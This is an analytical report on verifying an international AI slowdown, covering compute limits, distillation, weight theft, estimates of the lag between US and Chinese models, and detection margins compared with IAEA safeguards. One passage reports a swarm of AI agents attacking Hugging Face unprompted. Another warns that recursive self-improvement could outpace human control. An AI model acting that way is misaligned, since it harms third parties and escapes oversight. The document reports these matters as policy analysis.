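# Verifying an AI development slowdown when models are copied within months

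## What a slowdown would restrict and how models spread

An AI development slowdown is an agreed limit on how fast, or how far, governments and companies develop the most capable AI models. A pause is the strictest form, in which nobody trains a model beyond the level developers have already reached. Any such agreement needs verification, which means checking whether the parties are keeping to it.

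The parties that matter most are the United States, China and a small number of companies. The American companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI follow some months behind. The verifier could be a rival government, an international body or an auditor both sides accept.

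Supporters of a slowdown often compare it with nuclear arms control. Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, note in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that Russian and American inspectors counted warheads by hand at each other's bases for more than two decades. They think inspectors could check AI companies' work records in the same way. The comparison holds for inspection, but models spread more easily than warheads. A model is a file that people can copy, and even people without the file can learn a good deal from the model by asking it questions.

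### How a developer makes and runs a model

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random weights, gives the model a passage of text with the next word missing, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of words in a stage called pre-training.

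Post-training trains the resulting model further to improve its skills. In one common method, the model learns to imitate good examples. In the other, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning works well for programming because software can check whether a program passes its tests.

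Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. It does not change the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or post-train it without the original developer's consent or knowledge.

All of this takes compute, the work done by specialised chips, most of which are in large data centres. The size of a training run is measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. If 10,000 chips each perform a million billion operations a second for 100 days, the total is about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or somewhat less in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a developer must report a training run or may not carry it out.

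The split of compute between pre-training and post-training has changed quickly. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the research organisation GovAI, cites estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Post-training used about 5% of the two companies' compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share is projected to fall from 67% to 7%. If these estimates are even roughly right, a rule designed around one enormous pre-training run would cover a small part of what now makes models better.

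### What a slowdown could restrict

The simplest proposal is to cap the compute, measured in FLOP, that a developer may use for training over some period. Compute is the easiest ingredient to observe from outside, because it requires chips, buildings and electricity. It is less clear how much a cap would slow developers. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in an essay on how Chinese companies would respond to an American slowdown, points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the previous step. If the multiple were ten, a developer that gave up half its compute would fall back by only about three-tenths of a step. That is reassuring to a government afraid of losing its lead, but it also means that a mild cap would cause little delay.

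A ban on large runs forbids any single training run above a given number of FLOP but doesn't limit a developer's total. The verifier then has to look only for large runs, whereas a cap on the total requires adding up the small ones as well. If the threshold is at or below the size of the largest existing runs, the ban comes close to a pause. Some politicians want a pause. In November 2026, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

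A slowdown could also limit the use of AI to automate AI research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, could make AI systems advance faster than people can learn to understand and control them. Choussat and Khoja list what a limit might include. Inspectors could audit the jobs that use the most compute to see whether they are research into new capabilities, restrict how long AI agents work without supervision, monitor how much compute a company spends on running models internally, and bar AI systems from starting training runs or approving deployments. Much of the activity these measures cover is inference, so a verifier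 who counted only training FLOP would miss it.

Choussat and Khoja would extend the same inspections to post-training. Inspectors would measure a model before and after, and could block its deployment if it had gained too much capability. They could also keep a list of permitted subjects, such as medicine or training that makes a model harder to misuse. Such detailed rules fit current development practice better than a FLOP count does, but they require on-site inspectors, and someone has to decide how much gain is too much.

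Under delayed release, companies keep building models but hold each new one back longer for testing. ChinaTalk's essay does not count this as pacing, since capabilities grow as fast as before. The delay may still slow developers who learn from the released models. Suppose that learning from American models is worth six months of progress to Chinese developers. If American companies then hold their models for an extra six months, the Chinese developers lose roughly six months of fresh material, and the gap between the two may hardly change. Release dates are public, but they are of limited use for checking compliance because they reveal little about when a capability first existed. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in internal use for months.

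### How models spread

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a leading model and its appearing in a model that others hold. ChinaTalk prefers to describe the followers as "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind and keeping up takes less effort. The word is useful because capabilities spread by at least four routes, though public debate tends to attribute the whole effect to distillation.

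Open release is the most complete way for a model to spread. A developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them. The recipient gets the model's full capability, can run it on private machines, and can post-train it further or strip out its safeguards. The developer usually keeps the training data and much of the method, but nobody needs those to use the model. No one can recall the copies once they are published. A verifier will know when a model was released but not who holds it. Open release is a matter of national policy as well as company strategy. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing courting the rest of the world with open-source AI in the same weeks in which it held talks with Washington on AI.

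Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The distiller sends the stronger model many questions or tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without ever receiving the stronger model's weights. The distiller's model improves at whatever the questions covered, so a campaign built around programming improves its programming and perhaps little else. The distiller must already have a decent model and the chips to train it. It also needs some access to the stronger model, so delaying that model's release interrupts this route. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of running such campaigns, with millions of exchanges.

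Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything an open release would provide, but in secret, and can take models the developer never meant to release. Choussat and Khoja regard protection against a determined state as enormously difficult, because a government can bribe or coerce employees and attack a company's software and hardware suppliers. They argue that mutual inspection would therefore do the companies little harm, since rivals can steal their secrets anyway. This argument suits their proposal, but their essay offers no case of stolen frontier weights. It also raises a problem for them, because if weights leak that easily, someone could post-train a stolen copy elsewhere while inspectors were satisfied that every declared laboratory was obeying the rules.

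A competitor can learn which technique worked and which ones to skip from an engineer who changes employers, a published paper or a conversation at a party. It still has to gather the data, pay for the chips and do the training, but it spends less than the pioneer did. ChinaTalk describes a similar spread through vendors. Leading companies pay high prices for new reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring, and the vendors often sell them to more buyers at much lower prices some months later.

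How much the movement of people contributes is open to dispute. Some prominent people have returned to China, including Moonshot AI's chief executive Yang Zhilin and Tencent's chief AI scientist Yao Shunyu. Qian counters that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. That is good evidence against a general brain drain, but weaker evidence that ideas stay in the United States, because one person can take an idea abroad and a published idea can spread without anyone moving.

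The routes differ in how much computing the recipient must still do, which affects how easily a verifier can detect them. A company that has only picked up an idea must still do a full training run, which a verifier who monitors chips has some chance of noticing. A company that distills an existing model needs a smaller training run. Someone who has the weights needs only enough chips for inference, which monitoring designed to catch large training runs would not detect.

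### Finding out and acting

Verification is separate from enforcement, which means acting on what the verifier found. Inspectors who read a company's logs and report an undeclared training run have done verification, and enforcement begins when a government decides what to do about the report. Choussat and Khoja separate the two in their design, which would give inspectors read-only access and no power to operate anything. They also discuss means of pressure, such as export controls on chips or sabotage of a rival's suppliers, which governments could use even if the other side had refused all inspection.

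Verification and enforcement can fail independently. A verifier may prove a violation without any government responding, or a government may respond forcefully to a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. Copying makes enforcement harder, because a response that would have worked against one laboratory may come too late once several others have the same capability.

Opponents of a slowdown mostly object that it can't yet be verified. As Choussat and Khoja describe this view, no country would admit monitoring equipment that might leak its secrets, and the equipment that would protect those secrets is not yet robust against a hostile state, so an agreement must wait for years of research. They reply that human inspectors could start with the tools companies already use to monitor themselves. This would require each government to admit the other's inspectors to its most valuable companies, and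 neither has offered to do so.

### Where things stand in late 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not specify when to use those tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the message.

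Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. He gave two reasons for pacing, recursive self-improvement and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators (outside experts with access like that of employees), that companies in democracies agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him on the need to pace the frontier, and that Amodei also supported chip restrictions on China and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

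Those measures are central to Amodei's reasoning. In a passage that Qian quotes, he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She argues that without one, "get ahead first" can always serve as a reason not to slow down.

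In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of frontier development more generally. Congress has enacted none of these measures. Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads the proposals as a minimum and considers Anthropic's own safety standard woefully inadequate.

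On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", and NDTV Profit described it as legally unenforceable in its report on the signing that month.

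Governments have discussed AI more than they have reached agreements on it. The United States and China held talks on AI in September, and around Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

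Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The forum's leaders adopted a "Shenzhen Outlook" and three documents on trade, connectivity and innovation, according to *APEC Summit* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The main result on AI emerged after the meeting, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found that no written statement from the talks contains this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and would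 not restrict its development.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content, timetable or application. At the summit he had opposed any global regulation that might "control or stifle" the technology. The two positions are compatible if he means a purely bilateral arrangement, but there is no text yet to confirm this. In the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The presidents are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

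No binding slowdown exists within the United States or between it and China. If the two governments negotiate one, they will be dealing with models whose capabilities spread quickly. The research institute Epoch estimates, according to ChinaTalk, that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Some conclude that inspecting a few leading laboratories would be futile because competitors will soon have the same capabilities. Others answer that the followers keep up largely by drawing on the leaders' work, so limiting the leaders would slow both. Either way, negotiators need to know what a verifier can still establish if a capability reaches others within months.

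## Measuring how quickly others match the leading models

Epoch's seven-month average is one of many published figures for the diffusion lag. Those published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nine months, although nearly all of them come from the same procedure. The analyst chooses a measure of capability, finds the date a leading model first scored as high as the follower's model, and subtracts that date from the follower's release date. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) writes this as gap = D − T, where D is the day an open-weight model came out and T is the earliest day any proprietary model reached the same score.

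### A worked example

The most widely used measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks. A single benchmark is no use for comparisons over several years, because early models score close to zero on a hard one and recent models score close to 100% on an easy one. The index gets round this with a method from exam design called item response theory. As the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, each model has one number, its capability, and each benchmark has two. The benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is then

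score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

and a computer adjusts all the numbers together until the predictions come as close as possible to the real results. Models don't all have to take the same tests. The units are arbitrary: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, stands at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

DeepSeek released its V3.2 model on 1 December 2025. In Epoch's table it scores 144.60, with an uncertainty interval from 140.97 to 147.18. These are the American models on either side of those three numbers, all from the same edition of the table:

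| American model | Released | Score | Months before DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | 142.28 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 144.03 | 8.2 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 144.92 | 7.5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 147.42 | 4.8 |

The first American model to score at least 144.60 was o4-mini, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was 7.5 months behind. Counting from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last American leader that DeepSeek had overtaken, gives 8.2 months. Both figures are defensible, since companies release models in steps and no American model scored exactly 144.60. The six-point interval around DeepSeek's index score matters more than this choice, because it makes the lag uncertain by more than six months. If DeepSeek's real level was at the bottom of the interval, o1 had reached it 11.5 months earlier, and if it was at the top, the lag was a little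 under five months.

Comparing scores from different editions of the table causes errors, because Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results come in. In an edition published in May 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose to 146.46. The American models' scores rose too, with o4-mini's reaching 146.91, so the lag is still about 7.5 months. Someone who compared DeepSeek's new score with o4-mini's old one would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had overtaken it.

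### What counts as a match

Both the leaders' scores and the follower's are uncertain. Epoch AI accounted for this by bootstrapping when it compared open-weight and closed models in May 2026. It repeatedly drew a random sample from its benchmark results, allowing repeats, and refitted the whole index to each sample. An open-weight model counted as level with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. Epoch applied the test to every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. When it instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the same data gave a lag of six months.

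The 5% rule favors the follower, so the four-month figure is probably a low estimate. A rough check also suggests a longer lag. The average score gap over those months was 8 points. On scaling01's trend lines, OpenAI gains about 14 points a year and Anthropic about 18, excluding a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. At those rates, gaining 8 points takes between five and seven months.

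### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

All of these figures measure the backward-looking gap, which is the time since the leading models were at the follower's current level. A government that has just seen a dangerous capability appear in a leading model wants to know the forward-looking gap, which is the time until followers reach today's frontier. The two gaps are equal if leader and follower improve at the same steady pace, but they differ when the leader makes a jump.

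In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which scaling01 places at about 155.5 on Epoch's index, between two OpenAI models from February and March. That makes the backward-looking gap 4.4 to 5.3 months. Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. scaling01 puts it at about 161, after converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos Preview doesn't affect Kimi K3's backward-looking gap, because Kimi K3 scores well below it. A trend line through the leading Chinese models reaches 161 only in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, give a gap of a little under nine months, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months.

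Nobody can check these forecasts until a matching model appears. They also assume that Chinese developers will keep improving as they have so far. A slowdown would change that trend, including whatever those developers gain by following American releases.

### The main estimates

The seven-month figure above comes from repeating the worked example for every day since 2023. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and counts the months since the best American model was last at that level, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

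Epoch's averages for open-weight models are lower, at three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. The difference is surprising because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Epoch itself observes that the open-weight and Chinese gaps are similar. Part of the difference arises because the open-weight group also includes American models, such as Meta's Llama series. Much of the rest probably comes from the rule for what counts as a match.

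The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the month of the model's release, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Today reported that the model performed close to GPT-5, released in August 2025, on nine benchmarks across five areas.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, the only field it measured. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated company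 networks where the model must plan and carry out an entire attack by itself. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has few of them, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

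Estimates from the last months of 2026 are a little higher. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests, and quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, as putting the American lead at "six to nine months". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at six to seven months, and estimates that it would roughly double if Chinese developers could not follow the Americans so closely. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag might grow to nine months because of export controls, the state of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

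### Why the estimates disagree

Most of the spread in these estimates comes from the choice of benchmark. On AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on simulated networks, but it was only 3.4 months behind in yaroslavvb's calculation, which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, but scaling01 found it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Short programming problems and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, make up 58% of that index. Scaling01 thinks the index is a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general capability.

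Much of the excitement over Kimi K3 came from results like these. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest public models at building web pages, in tests by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. But K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems.

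A second group of estimates measures the gap in scores rather than months. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, tracks how far the best Chinese score falls below the best American one. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that this gap was 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after being between 10% and 15% over the preceding year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3% by October.

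Percentage gaps like these can shrink while the lag in months stays the same, because benchmark scores can't go above 100%. Under the formula for Epoch's index, a follower that stays the same distance behind in capability might score 62% on a test when the leader scores 73%, and 92% when the leader scores 95%. The gap between their scores falls from 11 points to three. The record low of 3% is therefore compatible with estimates from the same autumn that put the lag at six months or more.

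### How measurement goes wrong

Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks by training it on very similar tasks or keeping whichever version scores best. Its score then rises more than its usefulness on new problems. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, and thinks this is probably because open-weight developers optimize harder for public ones. If so, public benchmarks understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

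Private and new benchmarks mostly support this. Kimi K3's result on FrontierMath implies a lag of more than seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test in which models reason from photographs about assembling IKEA furniture, a skill few developers are likely to have trained for. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. That lag is longer than Epoch's four-month average from the spring, but tuning can't explain the whole difference because the two measurements cover different skills and use different matching rules.

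Some errors make the lag look too long. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on another company's computers, and a faulty installation there lowers the score without anyone noticing. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

A larger distortion comes from the dates. The estimates count from a model's public release rather than from its first use inside the company. The correction is simple in principle:

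true lag = measured lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

Scaling01, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the company's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was announced. The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, only in June, so an analyst who counted from Fable 5's release would miss about three and a half months of the lag. Scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 looked so close to the frontier mainly because American companies were holding back their best models. Outsiders can rarely correct for this because they seldom know how long either side has held a model, but an inspector with access to a company's records could.

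Skills also spread at different speeds, which an average hides. Moonshot reported Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or agentic work and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. Kimi K3 was well behind American models in hacking. The Decoder describes CAISI's trend lines, which begin in early 2025, as showing Chinese models consistently behind. CAISI warns that its figure for Kimi K3 is especially uncertain because it comes from one benchmark of 41 tasks. There are far fewer tests for dangerous skills, which verifiers care about most, than for programming.

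### Whether the lag is shrinking

The best evidence that the lag is shrinking comes from AISI, which measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months in July 2026. Because AISI used comparable tasks both times, its estimates are a better guide to the trend than any comparison between institutions. AISI does not claim that the trend will last, and its result does not show how soon open-weight models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

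In October Epoch AI found that open-weight models, led by Z.ai's GLM-5.3, were six to seven months behind on its own index of hacking ability. This result and AISI's earlier figure are weak evidence that the lag has begun to grow again, because they come from different tests and would both fit a constant lag of about six months. The rise in Epoch's general average from three months to four is equally weak evidence, since the first figure covers almost three years and the second covers five months.

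Short-term changes in the lag are hard to interpret because it grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model, then drops suddenly. In the edition of Epoch's table used for the worked example, Alibaba had a model at 145.26 by 25 July 2025, slightly above DeepSeek-V3.2's score. On that day China was 3.3 to 4 months behind, depending on which American model one counts from. No Chinese developer did clearly better over the next four months, so by 1 December the lag had roughly doubled, to between 7.5 and 8.2 months. An analyst would therefore have seen China catching up in July but falling back in December.

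Announcements tend to come when the lag is shortest, just after a follower has released an impressive model. This may be one reason why, as Qian describes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, commentators kept saying over the past year that China was catching up, while evaluations consistently showed Chinese models behind. At most, the figures show that the general lag has stayed at around half a year since 2025, with swings of several months either way.

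### Which lag to use

A verifier deciding how quickly to act on a violation needs the forward-looking gap for the capability at issue, counted from when the leader's model first worked inside the company. Underestimating this gap is safer than overestimating it. For hacking, that means planning on four months, the bottom of AISI's range, even though Epoch's later figure is higher. AISI similarly treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before others have the same capability without safeguards.

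If the agreement deals with open releases, the relevant lag is between closed and open-weight models, and it should be measured to the date the weights become available for download. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights on 27 July, according to Axios. Those eleven days are a small part of a six-month lag, but they matter a good deal to anyone who has to prepare for the release.

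A government deciding how much it can slow down without losing its lead should use a broad index that compares countries, and check it against private benchmarks. Epoch's estimate of seven months and CAISI's of eight are the best starting points. Neither counts models that companies haven't released, so the real lead may be longer, but a government would be unwise to count on extra months that it can't measure.

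If a follower suddenly catches up, it may have trained in secret or obtained someone else's weights, so a verifier can also use the lag to detect possible cheating. For this purpose, consistency matters more than accuracy, so the verifier should use the same private tests every time and rescore old models together with new ones. The lag doubled within five months of 2025 merely because no Chinese developer released a clearly better model, so a change of two or three months is not evidence of cheating. The verifier would have a much better reason to investigate if a follower matched a model that nobody outside the leading company had had access to.

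## Working out how much warning time a verifier has

Whether a lag of half a year is long enough depends on how quickly a verifier can discover a violation and how quickly governments can act on it. Call the diffusion lag L, the time needed to detect a violation D, and the time needed to respond R. Then

time margin = L − D − R

Suppose a company secretly trains a model that an agreement forbids. If the margin is positive, governments can deal with the company before anyone else has a model as good. If it is negative, others already have such a model by the time governments act, and shutting down the original project no longer contains the capability.

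### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Inspectors visit each laboratory every three months and never miss a violation while they are there. At worst, a company finishes its forbidden model just after a visit, so D is three months. Governments then need one month to agree on a response and carry it out.

| Diffusion lag (L) | Detection (D) | Response (R) | Time margin |
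|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 1 month | 8 months |
| 7 months | 3 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 0 |

Epoch's average lag for Chinese models is seven months, and the low end of AISI's range for hacking is four. Cutting the lag from 12 months to four shortens it by two-thirds but eliminates the whole margin, because inspectors and diplomats still need as much time as before.

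If the lag is four months, monthly visits would restore two months of margin. Unannounced visits would also help, because a company that knows the schedule can begin a violation just after a visit. On a fixed three-month schedule, that gives it almost three months before the next visit, compared with an average of six weeks for a violation that begins at a random time.

Frequent visits achieve little if inspectors often miss violations. Suppose each visit has a 50% chance of uncovering a violation. The verifier then needs four visits to be more than 90% sure of catching it (1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%), which takes up to a year on the three-month schedule. Even with a lag of 12 months, the margin would be minus one month.

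### When the clock starts

A verifier wants to know how long others will take to match a forbidden model after it first works. Part of that time passes before copying can begin, and the length of that delay depends on how the model spreads.

A model can be stolen as soon as its weights exist. The thief doesn't have to train anything, so a copy could appear within days or weeks. No inspection schedule can keep up with that, so the verifier's warning time depends on preventing the theft.

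For distillation, warning time starts when outsiders first gain access to the model, because a model that nobody outside can query cannot be distilled. Outsiders include ordinary customers, since anyone who receives a model's outputs can turn them into training data, as a commentary in War on the Rocks points out. The distiller then needs time to collect outputs and train on them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' industry body, lists the number of outputs and the compute available for training as two factors that determine how capable the copy becomes.

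Published cases give some idea of the scale of copying. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report on three Chinese companies that used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic later accused Alibaba alone of 151 million exchanges in three months, according to 80,000 Hours. A useful copy may need much less data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 model takes around 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that one of the three companies, MiniMax, could have taken 100 billion from Claude.

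Ideas can spread before anyone outside has used the model, because competitors who learn that something is possible know where to put their effort. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with limited public information. Even a rival that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months for the training run.

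A company that keeps a model to itself therefore gives the verifier more time before others can distill it. If distillers need four months from first access and the company uses the model internally for three months before selling it, the lag from the day the model first worked is seven months. The margin in the example then rises from zero to three months. A verifier can count on those three extra months only if nobody steals the weights in the meantime.

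### Nuclear inspectors' deadlines

Nuclear inspectors have worked to similar deadlines since the late 1970s. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civil uses to weapons. It starts from the conversion time, meaning the time a country would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes that the country has already built the necessary plants and has tested all the other parts of the weapon. The agency's timeliness goals then set how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes these goals for countries where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activity:

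| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion time corresponds to L and the goal to the longest acceptable D. For metal, the margin is negative even before counting the time needed to respond. Cochran finds the conversion time realistic because he calculates that American scientists in 1945 made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He is puzzled that the detection goal is three times as long. He thinks either period is far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, and that the agency's staff could not finish their report to its governing board in time. Inspections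 are less frequent than the goals require because the agency is short of money and some member countries resist them.

Governments have kept the system for decades despite this. One reason is deterrence, which the IAEA lists among the purposes of inspection. A country that expects inspectors to catch it early may never start. Deterrence could also work for AI. With a zero or negative margin, the verifier can't rely on stopping the spread of a forbidden model, but a company may still decide not to train one if it expects discovery and a heavy penalty.

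The comparison fails in other respects. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb, and inspectors can detect missing plutonium by comparing a plant's records with what they weigh and count there. They cannot detect the copying of a model this way, because its original weights stay in place. Governments can also measure how much stolen plutonium they have recovered, but they can never be sure that they have deleted the last copy of a model.

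Conversion times are also much more stable than diffusion lags. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives the same conversion times that Cochran quoted in 2005, whereas AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell by roughly a third in about a year. Fixed inspection intervals in an AI agreement could soon be out of date, so it would be better to tie them to regular measurements of the lag.

### More parties to watch and a smaller lead

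Each new holder of a capability also adds a party to monitor. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each party has a 5% chance per year of breaking the agreement undetected. The chance that no party does so in a given year is 86% with three parties and 36% with 20, even if the verifier can inspect 20 laboratories as thoroughly as three.

The number of parties can grow quickly because a developer that has distilled a leading model can become a source for others, particularly if it publishes its weights. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that a distiller can target single skills, so a verifier who watched only general benchmarks might overlook a developer that had acquired one dangerous skill.

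Not everyone who has a copy of a model can run it. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 are about 1.56 terabytes, and that the nonprofit Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for running the model as a service. Mozilla calls it open but "not runnable by most who hold it". In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the best overall, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. A verifier could therefore begin with holders who have enough hardware. This helps only partly, because anyone can rent chips, and the makers of one program for running models put the minimum for Kimi K3 at eight advanced chips, which is far too few to stand out.

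A shorter lag also makes leading countries less willing to slow down. Amodei claims that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Suppose American companies lead Chinese companies by seven months of progress at the normal pace, and the Chinese companies keep to that pace. If the American companies pause, the Chinese companies catch up after seven months. If the American companies slow to half speed instead, their lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 14 months. A four-month lead would last four months under a pause and eight months at half speed.

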